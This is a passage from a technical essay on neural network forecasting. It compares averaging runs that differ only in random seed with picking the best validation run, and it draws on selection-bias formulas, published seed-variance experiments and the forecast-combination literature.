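where $B$ is the seed variance. The earlier example had a noise variance of 4 and a seed variance of 3. With twelve monthly validation values, that gives $s = 2$, the figure assumed above. With 120 values it gives 0.63. Halving the luck takes four times as much data.

Validation windows in forecasting are often short, because the network can't train on the values in them, and the most recent values are usually the most useful for training. The number of forecasts in the window can also be misleading. For example, 100 twelve-step forecasts, each starting one step after the last, hold far less information than 100 independent forecasts, because neighbouring ones share eleven of their twelve outcomes.

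Real runs are rarely exactly equal. Some stray further from the centre, and some may have picked up a pattern that others missed. Suppose the runs' long-run MSEs vary with standard deviation $\tau$. If the true differences and the luck are both normally distributed, the share of the winner's lead over the average run that should survive on new data of the same kind is

$$\frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2 + s^2}$$

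The table applies this to ten runs with $\tau = 0.5$.

| Validation data | Standard deviation of luck | Winner's expected lead on validation data | Its expected lead on new data |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 12 months | 2.00 | 3.17 | 0.19 |
| 120 months | 0.63 | 1.24 | 0.48 |
| Unlimited | 0 | 0.77 | 0.77 |

As the validation window gets longer, the best run's lead over the others shrinks, but the run chosen does better on test data. A large lead on a short window is therefore a poor reason to trust a run.

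### Do lucky seeds stay lucky?

The most direct experiment on this comes from image recognition. In *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with Respect to Test Sets*, Jordan (2023) trained the same network repeatedly on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small pictures in ten classes, changing only the seed. There were 60,000 runs for each of four training lengths, from no training to 64 epochs. After 64 epochs, the average accuracy was 94.42 per cent, and some runs exceeded 95 per cent.

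Jordan then split the 10,000 test pictures into two halves. If some seeds really produce better networks, a run that does well on one half should also do well on the other. After 64 epochs, results on the two halves were almost unrelated. The top quarter of the runs on one half were only 0.02 percentage points better than average on the other, and the best run on the first half wasn't above average on the second.

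Jordan also estimated how much the runs would differ on an unlimited supply of similar pictures. After long training, a run's errors on different pictures were nearly independent, so it is possible to calculate how much test accuracy would vary by luck alone and subtract that from the variance observed. The standard deviation across runs was 0.149 percentage points on the test set, but only an estimated 0.033 on the unlimited supply. In terms of variance, about a twentieth of the variation was real. (The same subtraction would mislead a forecaster, because a run that is too high on one date is often too high on the next, and the method would count this as a lasting difference in quality.)

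In some of Jordan's experiments, some runs really were better than others. After only four epochs of training, the standard deviation between runs was 0.56 points on the test set and an estimated 0.52 on unlimited data, so a run that did well on one half of the test set usually did well on the other. Unstable training also produced real differences. When Jordan trained the large version of the language model BERT further on a small paraphrase task, accuracy varied by 2.24 points between runs, and nearly all of this variation (2.08) was real. For the smaller version, accuracy varied by 0.80 points but the real variation was only 0.21, and the top 15 per cent of seeds on validation data were only 0.09 points better than average on test data.

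Real differences also appeared when the test data differed in kind from the training data. For networks trained on ImageNet photographs, the estimated real standard deviation was 0.034 points on ordinary validation photographs and 0.257 on sketches of the same kinds of objects. Jordan had no explanation for this.

Neural forecasters may well resemble these exceptions more than the main result, because their training is often short, their datasets are small, and the future can differ from the past. But a real difference between runs helps an analyst choose only if it shows up in the validation data. Picking the best network for sketches requires sketches to test on, and forecasters have no equivalent, because their validation data all come from before any change.

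A forecaster can repeat the split-half check by scoring all the runs on two parts of the validation window and correlating the two sets of scores. With ten runs this is a weak test, because the correlation between unrelated scores has a standard deviation of about a third.

### Stopping and choosing on the same data

Early stopping usually uses the validation data before the analyst compares any runs. In *Neural networks for nonlinear regression with serially correlated disturbances* (2026), for example, it keeps the weights from the iteration with the lowest validation loss. Each run's validation score is then the lowest from many iterations. The best validation run has the lowest of these scores, so two rounds of selection have made it look better than it is.

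Early stopping makes a run look better than it is, especially if its validation error fluctuates a lot during training. This can change the ranking of runs. Suppose two runs both settle at an MSE of 8, and their validation errors then fluctuate independently from epoch to epoch, with a standard deviation of 0.2 for one run and 1 for the other. Over ten epochs, the expected minimum is 7.7 for the steadier run and 6.5 for the other. The less stable run will usually be selected, even though both settled at the same error.

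LeBaron and Weigend's *Evaluating Neural Network Predictors by Bootstrapping* (1994), a study of stock-market trading volume, shows that the best stopping point can differ between datasets. In a plot of one network's errors throughout training, the validation and test errors were lowest at different epochs. Around epoch 800, the network learned a feature of the training data that lowered the test error but raised the validation error.

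Choosing an epoch and choosing a run may also call for different criteria. In the classification experiments of *Don't stop me now* (2026), the metric of final interest was usually the best criterion for choosing among saved copies of a network after training. For deciding when to stop training, it was generally better to track the loss function used in training.

Roth's figures suggest that early stopping adds less to the bias than choosing between seeds does. Using the evaluation data for early stopping raised the AUC by 0.008, while picking the best of ten seeds raised it by 0.045. Successive epochs of one run produce very similar networks, so choosing among fifty epochs leaves much less room for luck than choosing among fifty separate runs.

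### Hard periods and changing patterns

The run with the lowest validation error can have a higher error on test data simply because the test period is harder to forecast. Suppose the average run has an MSE of 8 on validation data and 12 on test data, while the winning run has 5 and 11.5. The winner's MSE rises by 6.5, but the average run's also rises by 4. Only the remaining 2.5, by which the winner's lead shrinks from 3 to 0.5, can be attributed to selection bias or to a change in which runs forecast well.

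The changes in loss that all models share can be much larger than the differences between models. *Efficient Hyperparameter Search for Non-Stationary Model Training* (2025) tracks five models over 24 days of online advertising data. Each model's loss varied far more over time than the models differed from one another, and all five losses rose and fell in similar ways. The paper therefore compares models by the difference in their losses over the same period. Runs with different seeds should be compared in the same way, never by scores from different periods.

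LeBaron and Weigend compared how much test error varies with the data split and with the network. They used about 6,200 trading days on the New York Stock Exchange, from December 1962 to September 1987. They trained a new network on each of 2,523 random splits, with 1,500 days for testing, 1,500 for validation and the rest for training. They also trained 697 networks on a single split. Test error varied much more across the splits than across the 697 networks. Those networks differed in size and learning rate as well as starting weights, so changing only the seed would probably have mattered even less.

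Most of the variation across splits came from how easy or hard the test days were to forecast. LeBaron and Weigend fitted a linear regression on each split, and across splits its error had a correlation of 0.936 with the network's. An easy test set lowers every run's error, so this variation explains why a validation score is a poor guide to the size of the test error. It does less to explain why rankings change. But the narrow spread among the 697 networks suggests there was little to gain from choosing between them. LeBaron and Weigend also found that the networks' forecasts for many individual days were so close together that neither selecting nor combining networks could have improved them much.

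Their splits mixed days from all 25 years, so the results don't show the effect of drift, a change over time in the pattern to be forecast. Drift can reverse a ranking even when the validation window is long enough to make luck negligible. In the earlier example of sales that stopped growing, a run that projected the growth accurately, such as the one that forecast 1,060, would score better on validation data from the years of growth. The run that forecast 1,055 came closer to the outcome of 1,000, but a longer validation window from the years of growth would only make the analyst more confident in the other run.

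The best training length can change when the data shift. *Model-Agnostic Online Certificate-Driven Calibration for Time Series Forecasting Under Distribution Shift* (2026) compares networks trained for 5, 20 and 100 epochs on their forecasts before and during the COVID-19 pandemic. For a temporal convolutional network, which slides learned filters along the series, 20 epochs were best before the pandemic, with an MSE of 3.93 against 6.27 for five epochs. During the pandemic, five epochs were best, with 17.79 against 22.67 for 20 epochs. Choosing the number of epochs on pre-pandemic data would therefore have given an MSE 27 per cent higher during the pandemic than training for five epochs. For another network, Autoformer, 100 epochs were best in both periods, so a shift doesn't always change the ranking. These comparisons are between training lengths rather than seeds, but the same problem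 arises when choosing among runs.

Even gradual drift biases the choice, because validation data normally lie between the training data and the test data. *Understanding the Limits of Deep Tabular Methods with Temporal Shift* (2025) compares two ways of splitting tables of dated records, with the same training and test data in both. In one, the test data were much further from the training data than the validation data were. Performance differed notably between the two splits, most of all for methods that use ensembles, possibly because ensembles reduce variance but not the bias that comes from using the validation set to decide how their members train. Averaging runs doesn't remove this bias if unrepresentative validation data determined when every run stopped training.

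### How often does validation find the best forecaster?

Cerqueira, Torgo and Soares (2021), in *Model Selection for Time Series Forecasting*, studied 3,111 series, most of them daily and all with at least a few hundred values. For each series they compared 50 models built from 11 algorithms, including random forests, linear regressions and multilayer perceptrons. They used each of ten validation methods to choose a model based on the first 70 per cent of the series, and used the last 30 per cent as test data.

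The methods found the best model for only 7 to 10 per cent of the series, though choosing at random would have found it for just 2 per cent. The chosen model was usually almost as good as the best one. Its root mean squared error (the square root of the MSE) was higher by a median of 0.28 to 0.58 per cent, depending on the method. With every method, the difference was much larger on some series.

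The worst method was a single holdout, which uses one stretch at the end of the available data for validation. This is also the usual arrangement when networks train with early stopping. Its median loss was 0.58 per cent overall. On the 371 series with fewer than 1,000 values, it was 2.25 per cent, compared with 1.19 per cent for the best method.

These candidates were different algorithms, so the results don't transfer directly to seeds. Runs that differ only in seed are usually closer in quality, which makes the best one harder to find but a wrong choice less harmful. The model that scored best of the 50 on the test data was also partly lucky, so the true loss from imperfect selection was probably even smaller than measured.

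In a newer experiment, *Series-wise Cross-validation for Global Time Series Forecasting*, Cerqueira, Oliveira and Roque (2026) tested only neural forecasters, using ten network designs on 11 datasets with 5,776 series in total. The networks are global models, meaning one network learns from all the series in a dataset. In the main experiment, 30 per cent of the series appeared only in the test data, to imitate new products or customers. They compared the usual validation on later dates with six methods that also validate on series left out of training, and repeated everything with three seeds.

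| Measure | Validation on later dates | Range over all seven methods |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Share of cases in which the best design won | 27.3% | 15.2–36.4% |
| Average regret, in MASE | 0.034 | 0.016–0.044 |
| Share of models whose error validation underestimated | 32.4% | 25.5–37.3% |

A random choice among ten designs would be right 10 per cent of the time. With 11 datasets and three seeds there were only 33 cases, so the accuracies correspond to between 5 and 12 correct choices, and the differences between methods are uncertain. Choosing designs by validation on later dates led to an average MASE of 0.883, and the regret of 0.034 is about 4 per cent of that. When all the series were available for training, its regret fell to 0.012, the lowest of the seven methods.

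Accuracy and regret gave different rankings of the methods. One method found the best design in 15.2 per cent of cases and another in 36.4 per cent, but both had an average regret of 0.019. The less accurate method's mistakes must have been smaller on average. How often validation picks the best model is therefore a poor measure of how much performance is lost through selection.

Validation underestimated the error for only about a quarter to a third of the models, so it more often overestimated it. This doesn't contradict selection bias, because the count includes every model, not just those that scored best in validation. But it does mean that the best model's error need not rise on test data. One likely reason for the overestimates is that Cerqueira and colleagues retrained each network on all the available data before the final test, and the extra, more recent data would tend to lower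 its error.

### What research on model tuning adds

Choosing hyperparameters on validation data raises the same statistical problem, and researchers have studied it on a much larger scale. Schneider and colleagues reanalysed published records of tuning searches on many datasets. They looked for overtuning, in which the final configuration has lower validation error but higher test error than a configuration that was the best on validation data earlier in the same search.

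About 60 per cent of the searches had no overtuning. In about 10 per cent, it was severe enough that the final choice was worse on test data than the first configuration tried. These percentages exclude the 38.5 per cent of searches in which tuning barely improved the test score.

Schneider and colleagues analysed one set of experiments more closely to estimate what affects the odds of overtuning. Going from 500 to 5,000 observations cut the odds by nearly half. Replacing a single holdout with five repeats of five-fold cross-validation, which trains and validates the model on 25 different splits of the data, cut them by more than a third. The odds for a multilayer perceptron were about 3.3 times those for a penalised linear model.

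In *Simple Meta-Learning for HPO and CASH Using Performance Representations* (2026), validation and test regret fell together over 200 evaluations, with only small gaps between them, and no search method would have benefited much from stopping early. Noisy validation was more of a problem in *Beyond Foundation Models* (2026), which selects sets of configurations for tabular data. Some configurations ranked well on validation data but not on test data. Selection worked better when it used 16 resamplings of both the validation data and the configurations used for comparison, and resampling the validation data alone gave 60 to 84 per cent of that improvement.

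These results suggest that selection on validation data usually works acceptably when the candidates really differ and there is plenty of validation data. Choosing among seeds for a single series usually meets neither condition.

Repeated cross-validation can help an analyst choose training settings, but it can't show which of ten finished runs is best. A setting such as the learning rate plays the same role in every training run, so the analyst can judge it more reliably by averaging its scores over several splits of the data. Training again with the same seed on different data produces a different network, and there is little reason to expect a seed that did well on one split to do well on another. The only way to compare the ten runs more reliably is to use more validation data that none of them has trained on.

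### Suilin's winning entry

In 2017, the data-science contest site Kaggle ran a competition to forecast the daily traffic of about 145,000 Wikipedia pages. Artur Suilin won it with a recurrent network, which reads a series one day at a time and carries information forward. Suilin (2018) published the code and explained how the model worked in *kaggle web traffic*.

Suilin tried two kinds of validation. The first trained on some pages and validated on others over the same dates. Scores on the held-out pages closely followed the training scores but were almost unrelated to accuracy on future dates, so Suilin called this split useless for the problem. The second validated on later dates, which matched the task better but kept recent patterns out of the training data. With 300 days of history and a 100-day forecast to make, holding back the last 100 days for validation leaves a 200-day gap between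 the end of the training data and the start of the real forecast period.

Suilin reported that validation scores correlated very weakly with future results, even when the validation data came from later dates. The network's performance also fluctuated widely from one training step to the next and differed between seeds, and some runs failed altogether. Suilin concluded that early stopping was no use here and that relying on one seed and one stopping point would be a gamble.

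The winning entry therefore used validation on later dates to tune the design, but Suilin trained the final models on all the data, with no validation set. Three runs with different seeds each saved ten copies of their weights between steps 10,500 and 11,500, when Suilin expected the network to be well trained but not yet overfitted. Each copy's weights were a moving average over recent training steps. The final forecast was the average of all 30 copies' forecasts. Its sMAPE on future data was about the same as on the earlier validation data.

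This practitioner's account is limited as evidence because Suilin gave no figure for the correlation and didn't report how the best single validation run would have scored. The entry also averaged over seeds, training steps and weights, and used more recent training data, so we can't tell how much each contributed. Suilin's tuning results do fit the idea that the candidates differed little in validation score. An automated search over the network's settings found no clear optimum, and the best configurations had very different settings but nearly the same score.

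## When should the combination beat the best validation run?

Averaging the runs helps when their forecasts disagree, while picking the best validation run helps when some runs are really better and the validation data show which. An analyst can compare the two gains using a rough formula for each.

### An approximate condition

Here $V$ is the seed variance averaged over all test targets, written as $B$ in earlier formulas. A single run has an expected MSE of $A+V$ and the mean forecast of $K$ runs has $A+V/K$, so averaging lowers the expected MSE by $(1-1/K)V$ relative to the average run.

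For selection, let $s$ be the standard deviation of test MSE across runs. (This is the whole spread, whereas $s$ earlier stood for the part due to luck.) Let $r$ be the correlation across runs between validation MSE and test MSE. If the relation is roughly a straight line, a run whose validation MSE is one standard deviation below average has an expected test MSE about $rs$ below average. The lowest of $K$ normally distributed validation scores lies $e_K$ standard deviations below the mean on average, where $e_K$ is the expected maximum of $K$ standard normal draws. It is 0.56 for two runs, 1.54 for ten and 2.51 for 100. Selection therefore gains about $r\,s\,e_K$, and the mean should have the lower expected MSE when

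$$\left(1-\frac{1}{K}\right)V \;>\; r\,s\,e_K$$

The left side is exact in expectation, but the right side is an approximation that can fail badly when the runs' errors are far from normal. Selection bias doesn't need a separate term, because $r$ already determines how much of the winner's validation lead carries over to new data. Chance variation in the test data raises $s$ but lowers $r$, and their product stays about the same.

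In the earlier example of ten runs with an average MSE of 8, averaging the forecasts lowers the MSE by 2.7. Selecting the best validation run lowers it by 0.19 with twelve months of validation data, and by only 0.77 with unlimited validation data.

Selection beats averaging only if $rs$ exceeds a threshold that falls slowly as the number of runs grows. The threshold is $0.89V$ with two runs, $0.58V$ with ten and $0.39V$ with 100.

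### Two cases with ten runs

If ten runs have an average MSE of 0.40, of which $V = 0.06$ is seed variance, averaging their forecasts lowers the MSE by $0.9 \times 0.06 = 0.054$.

If $s = 0.02$, selection gains at most $1.54 \times 0.02 = 0.031$, when $r = 1$. The mean still beats selection even if the validation data rank the runs perfectly.

If $s = 0.10$, selection could gain up to 0.154. It matches the combination when $0.154\,r = 0.054$, so it does better than the combination once $r$ exceeds about 0.35.

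The spreads that Abeywickrama and colleagues measured over five seeds are closer to the first case. The largest was 0.013, on a mean MSE of 0.468. With ten such runs, perfect selection would gain 0.020, and averaging the forecasts would gain as much if $V$ were 0.022, or 5 per cent of the MSE. At another horizon on the same series the spread was 0.001, and a $V$ of less than half a per cent of the MSE would be enough. $V$ can't be calculated from the scores alone, but it would have to be quite small for selection to have a chance of beating the average.

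### Why runs can disagree and still score the same

Runs can disagree and still have equal errors, as in the earlier example of forecasts of 9 and 11 for an outcome of 10. *Measuring training variability from stochastic optimization using robust nonparametric testing* (2024) makes the same point about classifiers with nearly the same test accuracy. In Jordan's experiment, 36.2 per cent of 60,000 networks classified one picture correctly and 60.7 per cent classified another correctly. If the two results were independent, 21.97 per cent would get both right, and 21.83 per cent did. Over 10,000 pictures, such independent errors average out, so networks that disagree on individual pictures still get a similar number right overall.

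The same averaging-out happens in forecasts. As before, a run's MSE contains the products of its deviations from the centre with the centre's errors, plus its squared deviations. If the deviations are normal and independent across $n$ test targets, these two parts give

$$s \approx \sqrt{\frac{4AV + 2V^2}{n}}$$

With $A = 0.34$ and seed variance $V = 0.06$, $s$ falls from 0.021 for 200 targets to 0.007 for 2,000, while $V$ stays the same however long the test period is. The differences in score here are also entirely due to chance, so $r$ is near zero.

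Real deviations often persist from one date to the next, which makes $s$ larger and means some runs really are better. But the benefit to selection is limited. Suppose that, for every run, the product of its deviation from the centre and the centre's error averages zero over a long period. Then run $m$ has a long-run MSE of $A$ plus its average squared deviation, so its MSE can't be below $A$. The mean of $K$ runs has an expected MSE of $A + V/K$, so even the best possible run would beat it by at most $V/K$, or 0.006 in the example.

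A run can win by more only if it systematically corrects the centre's errors. It must have learned something that most other runs did not, or the other runs must have made similar errors. The gain of 0.154 in the second case is possible only with such runs.

### Where selection has a real chance

Failed runs are the clearest example, because they move the centre away from the truth. Suppose nine healthy runs have a seed variance of 0.03 around a shared centre, and each has an MSE of 0.37. A tenth run diverged in training and its forecasts are always 3 units too high, so its MSE is about 9.3.

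| Forecast | Expected MSE |
| --- | --- |
| Average of the ten runs' MSEs | 1.27 |
| Mean of all ten forecasts | 0.43 |
| One healthy run | 0.37 |
| Mean of the nine healthy runs | 0.34 |

One failed run is enough to make the mean forecast worse than a healthy run's. Selection beats the mean by avoiding the failed run, which any validation set would expose, but dropping that run and averaging the rest is better still. The approximation breaks down here. The ten MSEs have a standard deviation of 2.8, so with $r = 1$ the formula predicts a gain of 4.4 from selection, more than three times the average run's MSE. An analyst should remove failed runs before using the formula.

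Milder instability can also make runs differ in quality. When Jordan doubled the learning rate from its best value, the standard deviation of test accuracy rose only from 0.148 to 0.168 percentage points, but the estimated variance in the runs' real quality rose about fivefold.

Larger differences usually come from mixing network designs. Saidd (2026), in *A Controlled Comparison of Deep Learning Architectures for Multi-Horizon Financial Forecasting*, trained nine designs with three seeds each to forecast hourly prices of cryptocurrencies, currencies and stock indices. One design, a recurrent network called an LSTM, often failed to converge. Its root mean squared error averaged 7.6 times the best design's on cryptocurrencies and 33 times on currencies. An equal-weighted mean of all nine designs would include a ninth of the LSTM's error, which on currencies is more than three times the best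 design's error.

Saidd attributes at most 0.04 per cent of the variance in error to the seed. That figure probably understates how much runs differ from seed to seed, because it measures whether a given seed does better or worse on average across all designs and assets, and there is no reason why one seed should suit every network. A better guide is the share of the variance between runs that comes from their design, which was at least 96.7 per cent in all six asset and horizon pairs for which Saidd reports it.

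*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) gives similar evidence. Its probes are small classifiers that take a language model's internal activations as input, and each design was trained with 100 seeds. Picking the seed with the lowest validation loss instead of the median seed lowered test loss by a mean of 0.008 and a median of 0.003 across designs. Switching from one simple design to the best one lowered it by 0.039. Dividing the mean gain from picking a seed by $e_{100} = 2.51$ gives an $rs$ of only about 0.003. The seed with the lowest test loss was often much better than the chosen one, though some of that gap must be luck on the test data.

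A plain average can lose to its best member when the candidates are different kinds of model and there is plenty of data to learn from. Cawood and van Zyl (2022), in *Evaluating State of the Art, Forecasting Ensembles- and Meta-learning Strategies*, combined four statistical methods with one neural forecaster on the M4 competition's series. On the yearly, quarterly and monthly series, the plain average had an OWA of 0.847, worse than the neural forecaster's 0.825. Methods that learned to pick a model based on each series' features scored 0.798 to 0.805, and the best method for learning weights scored 0.788. These methods learned from the outcomes of thousands of other series, which an entrant in the competition wouldn't have had. They could also learn rules such as that one model suits strongly seasonal series, but there is no similar rule for choosing between seeds.

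A high $r$ needs a long validation period that resembles the data to be forecast. In the main experiment by Cerqueira and colleagues, some series were new at test time. Choosing designs by their error on held-out series gave a lower average MASE (0.858) than choosing them by their error on later dates (0.883). About 70 per cent of that difference came from a single dataset with 21 series, so the size of the difference is uncertain. When every series was available in training, validation on later dates did better, with 0.849 against 0.864 for held-out series.

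These results suggest using validation data to choose a design, since designs often differ a lot, and then averaging several runs of that design with different seeds.

### Estimating V, s and r from past forecasts

A forecaster can estimate all three quantities using several past forecast origins, the dates from which forecasts start. At each origin, the forecaster trains $K$ runs on only the data available at that date, with the usual validation split, and scores them on the period that followed.

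- For $V$, take the variance of the $K$ forecasts for each target, dividing by $K-1$, and average over targets and origins. This needs no outcomes, so the forecaster can also check it on the current forecast.
- For $s$, take the variance of the $K$ test MSEs at each origin, average these variances over origins, and take the square root.
- For $r$, subtract each origin's average from its validation and test MSEs, pool the differences from all origins, and correlate them. Without the subtraction, a stretch of volatile years would raise both scores for every run and create a correlation that is no help in choosing between runs.

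It makes sense to start with $V$ and $s$, because $r$ is the hardest of the three to estimate. If $(1-1/K)V$ is larger than $s\,e_K$, the mean should beat the best validation run whatever $r$ is. Otherwise $r$ matters. With ten runs per origin, using eight origins instead of one cuts the standard deviation due to chance in the estimate of $r$ from about 0.33 to about 0.12, but requires training 80 networks.

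A version that needs less compute keeps one set of ten runs and scores them from successive origins within a long held-out period, without retraining. This gives better estimates of $V$ and $s$ for those ten runs, but $r$ is still estimated from ten networks.

The forecaster should also compare the mean with the best validation run directly at each origin. Eight origins give only eight comparisons, so one unusual year can decide the result. The formula is usually less noisy because it uses every run, not just the best one at each origin, but it depends on the approximation. If the formula and the direct comparison disagree, a failed run or a very skewed set of errors is a likely cause.

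### Dropping failures and averaging the best few

An analyst can also drop only the runs that have plainly failed and average the rest. Failed runs are so much worse than the others that even a short validation period identifies them. *Forecast combinations* (Wang, Hyndman and colleagues, 2022), a review of fifty years of research, describes a rule that uses the outlier limits of a boxplot to find a sharp drop in performance and excludes the forecasts beyond it. Over four datasets, the rule did better than selecting one forecast or combining all of them. These pools contained different forecasting methods, but the rule is easy to apply to runs that differ only in their random seed.

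A stronger form of selection ranks the runs by validation error and averages the best $q$ of them. The winning entry in the M4 competition averaged its best-performing networks in this way, as Cawood and van Zyl describe. The approximate condition extends to this case. If the chosen runs disagree with one another as much as the others do, the gain over the average run is

$$r\,s\,e_{q,K} + \left(1-\frac{1}{q}\right)V$$

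where $e_{q,K}$ is the expected average of the $q$ largest of $K$ standard normal draws. For ten runs it is 1.54 for the best one, 1.07 for the best three, 0.74 for the best five and zero for all ten. The table uses $V = 0.06$ again.

| $s$ | $r$ | Best run | Mean of best three | Mean of best five | Mean of all ten |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Any | 0 | 0.000 | 0.040 | 0.048 | 0.054 |
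| 0.02 | 0.3 | 0.009 | 0.046 | 0.052 | 0.054 |
| 0.02 | 1 | 0.031 | 0.061 | 0.063 | 0.054 |
| 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.054 | 0.077 | 0.074 | 0.054 |
| 0.10 | 0.7 | 0.108 | 0.115 | 0.100 | 0.054 |

When $s = 0.10$ and $r = 0.35$, the best run and the mean of all ten tie, but the mean of the best three beats both by a wide margin. Using three runs instead of one achieves two thirds of the possible gain from averaging and loses less than a third of the gain from selection. Averaging the best five is never far behind the best choice in the table, and loses only 0.006 when the validation data are useless.

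The table probably makes the middle columns look somewhat better than they should. Runs with low errors tend to lie closer to the centre, and so to one another, which leaves less disagreement for averaging to remove. For runs that differ only in seed, with $r$ near zero, averaging all the runs that haven't failed is still the best option.

### Why equal weights are hard to beat

Instead of dropping runs, an analyst can give each run $m$ a weight $w_m$, with weights that sum to one. Before anyone looks at a validation result, runs that differ only in seed are interchangeable, because nothing distinguishes run 3 from run 7 except an arbitrary number. The errors peculiar to each run are independent with the same variance, so the expected MSE of the weighted mean is

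$$A + V\sum_{m=1}^{K} w_m^2$$

The sum of the squared weights is smallest, at $1/K$, when the weights are equal. Any other weights increase the expected error unless they reflect real information about which runs are better. When runs differ only in their seed, that information can come only from data such as the validation results.

The theory of forecast combination does offer a formula for the best weights. For two unbiased forecasts with mean squared errors $m_1$ and $m_2$, and an average product of errors $p$, the first should get

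$$w_1 = \frac{m_2 - p}{m_1 + m_2 - 2p}$$

Suppose two runs from the running example are equally good, each with a true MSE of 0.40, and $p = 0.34$. The correct weights are then one half each. If, by luck, the first run's validation MSE is 0.38 and the second's is 0.42, the formula gives weights of 0.67 and 0.33, even when the estimate of $p$ is exact. If the scores are 0.36 and 0.44, the weights are 0.83 and 0.17, and 44 per cent of the gain from averaging is lost. At 0.34 and 0.46, the first run gets all the weight, so the combination is the same as picking the best validation run. Any larger gap gives the second run a negative weight.

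The weights are this sensitive because the runs' errors are so highly correlated. The denominator is only 0.12, so small errors in the estimated variances and covariances change the weights a lot. With ten runs, there are 55 of them to estimate, possibly from a dozen months of validation data.

Weighting each run by the inverse of its validation MSE ignores the correlations and is much safer. With scores of 0.38 and 0.42, the weights are 0.525 and 0.475, so the result barely differs from an equal average. Raising the inverse errors to a higher power gradually moves the weights from averaging towards selecting the best run. Wang and colleagues report that combinations that ignored the correlations did better in several large comparisons than those that used them.

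Simple averages repeatedly beat weighting schemes that should be better in theory, a pattern researchers call the forecast combination puzzle. Most explanations rely on error in estimating the weights. *On the Forecast Combination Puzzle* (2015) describes evidence that estimated weights can vary so much that they are often further from the true optimum than equal weights are. *Solving the Forecast Combination Puzzle* (2023) gives a different explanation. In its analysis of standard tests of forecast accuracy, estimating the weights adds, to a first approximation, no sampling variability, and variability in the underlying models can outweigh even large differences due to the weights.

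That second account relies on large-sample theory, which fits poorly with a seed ensemble and a short validation window, so estimation error seems the more relevant explanation here. Either way, the puzzle is less surprising for seeds than for different models. Different models usually have unequal optimal weights, so a simple average sacrifices some accuracy to avoid estimating them. Equal weights are optimal for seeds before validation, and the validation results that might justify changing them are mostly luck.

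Some methods update the weights according to recent performance. In *Forecast-Then-Optimize Deep Learning Methods*, a review of ways to improve finished forecasts, Jiang, Feng and colleagues (2025) point out that fixed weights can't respond when models become more or less reliable, and that adaptive weights often do better. For runs that differ only in their seed, adaptive weights would help only if a run that did well last month tended to do well next month, because otherwise each update would reflect new chance differences between the runs.

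An analyst who still wants to use the validation scores can start from equal weights and shrink the differences between the scores before using them to adjust the weights. In the earlier example with twelve months of validation data, only 6 per cent of the winner's lead was expected to last, so a lead of 2 in MSE should count as about 0.12.

### Heskes's method between averaging and selection

*Balancing Between Bagging and Bumping* (Heskes, 1996) reports a test of a way of weighting networks that uses both their accuracy and the disagreement between them. For each of six department stores in the Netherlands, Heskes trained 100 networks with four hidden nodes on sales figures. Each network had its own bootstrap sample, drawn at random with replacement from roughly 500 cases. A sample leaves out about 37 per cent of the cases, and Heskes used these as validation data to decide when to stop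 training.

Bagging averages all the networks. Bumping keeps the one with the lowest error on all the data used for training and stopping. Heskes's method, balancing, chooses non-negative weights that sum to one and minimise

$$\sum_i w_i E_i - \frac{1}{2}\sum_{i,j} w_i w_j D_{ij}$$

where $D_{ij}$ is the average squared difference between the forecasts of networks $i$ and $j$, and $E_i$ is the error of network $i$ on new data. This is the ambiguity identity for a weighted mean. The disagreements $D_{ij}$ need no outcomes, but the errors $E_i$ are unknown. To estimate them, Heskes compared each network's validation error with the average error on the same cases of all the networks that had them as validation data. This kept a network from looking bad merely because its validation cases were hard.

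| Method | Average reduction in test error, relative to a single network |
| --- | --- |
| Bumping (keep the apparent best) | 3% |
| Bagging (average all) | 11% |
| Weights chosen for disagreement alone | 17% |
| Balancing | 22% |
| Best single network, chosen on the test data | 22% |
| Best weights, chosen on the test data | 30% |

Choosing the best network every time would have gained twice as much as averaging did, so $s$ was large enough for selection to beat averaging. The actual choice achieved about a seventh of that gain, and at one store it was 7 per cent worse than an average network. Bumping compares the networks partly on data they were trained on, so selection on clean validation data would probably have done better. The network that did best on the roughly 100 test cases also owed part of its result to luck.

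Balancing gave weight to only about 8 of the 100 networks on average, and it beat bagging at all six stores. It also beat bagging on a housing dataset, especially with many networks, but its gain varied more than bagging's from one set of networks to another.

Heskes's networks had different training samples as well as different starting weights, so some could be much better than others. For runs that differ only in seed, every $D_{ij}$ is about $2V$ and every $E_i$ is about $A+V$. Putting these values into Heskes's formula gives $A + V\sum_i w_i^2$ again, which is smallest when the weights are equal.

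## What have direct comparisons found?

A direct test requires training several networks that differ only in seed, picking one on validation data, averaging the forecasts of all of them, and comparing the two forecasts on later data. Few published experiments do exactly this. Most use networks that also differ in architecture or training data, or compare the ensemble with the average run or some other method. One well-known experiment that comes close found no benefit from averaging over seeds.

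### The pound and the dollar

In *Time series forecasting with neural network ensembles*, Zhang and Berardi (2001) forecast the exchange rate between the British pound and the US dollar, comparing several kinds of ensemble with the usual practice of keeping the best single network. Combining networks with the same architecture but different random starting weights did not improve accuracy. Combining networks with different architectures consistently did better than the best single network. Training each network in an ensemble on a different part of the data also gave better results than training them all on the full data.

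If the ensemble that varied only the starting weights was an ordinary mean, it probably failed to beat the best network for one of two reasons. Either the networks' forecasts hardly differed, or the chosen network was better than the average network by about as much as averaging reduced the error. Zhang and Berardi's results support the first reason, since they found that reducing the correlation among the members' forecasts was the key to success. Exchange rates are also very noisy, so variance from the starting weights was probably a small share of the error. None of the ensembles improved significantly on a random walk, which forecasts no change from the latest rate.

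Zhang and Berardi's paper is easy to cite for more than it found. *Neural Network Ensembles for Time Series Forecasting* (Landassuri-Moreno and Bullinaria, 2009) cites it as evidence that ensembles can beat any individual network. That is fair for the ensembles in the 2009 paper, whose members have different architectures. Kourentzes and colleagues also start from the general claim that an ensemble outperforms a single "best" network, but they study networks that differ only in their starting weights. For that kind of ensemble, Zhang and Berardi's result is evidence against the claim.

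In *An Evaluation of Neural Network Ensembles and Model Selection*, Barrow, Crone and Kourentzes (2010) still considered it an open question when ensembles beat model selection. They compared mean and median ensembles with model selection on synthetic series, varying the number of networks and choosing ensemble members either at random or by performance. Synthetic series suit this question well because researchers know how the data were generated and can separate unavoidable noise from the network's errors.

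### Evolved networks on 21 series

Landassuri-Moreno and Bullinaria compared averaging with a network that had actually been selected. They forecast 30 steps ahead on 21 series, including chaotic systems, river flows, sunspots and share prices. An evolutionary algorithm kept a population of 20 networks, changed their connections and nodes over 300 generations, and ranked them by error on data held back for that purpose. They repeated the search 30 times for each series and measured the final error on separate test data.

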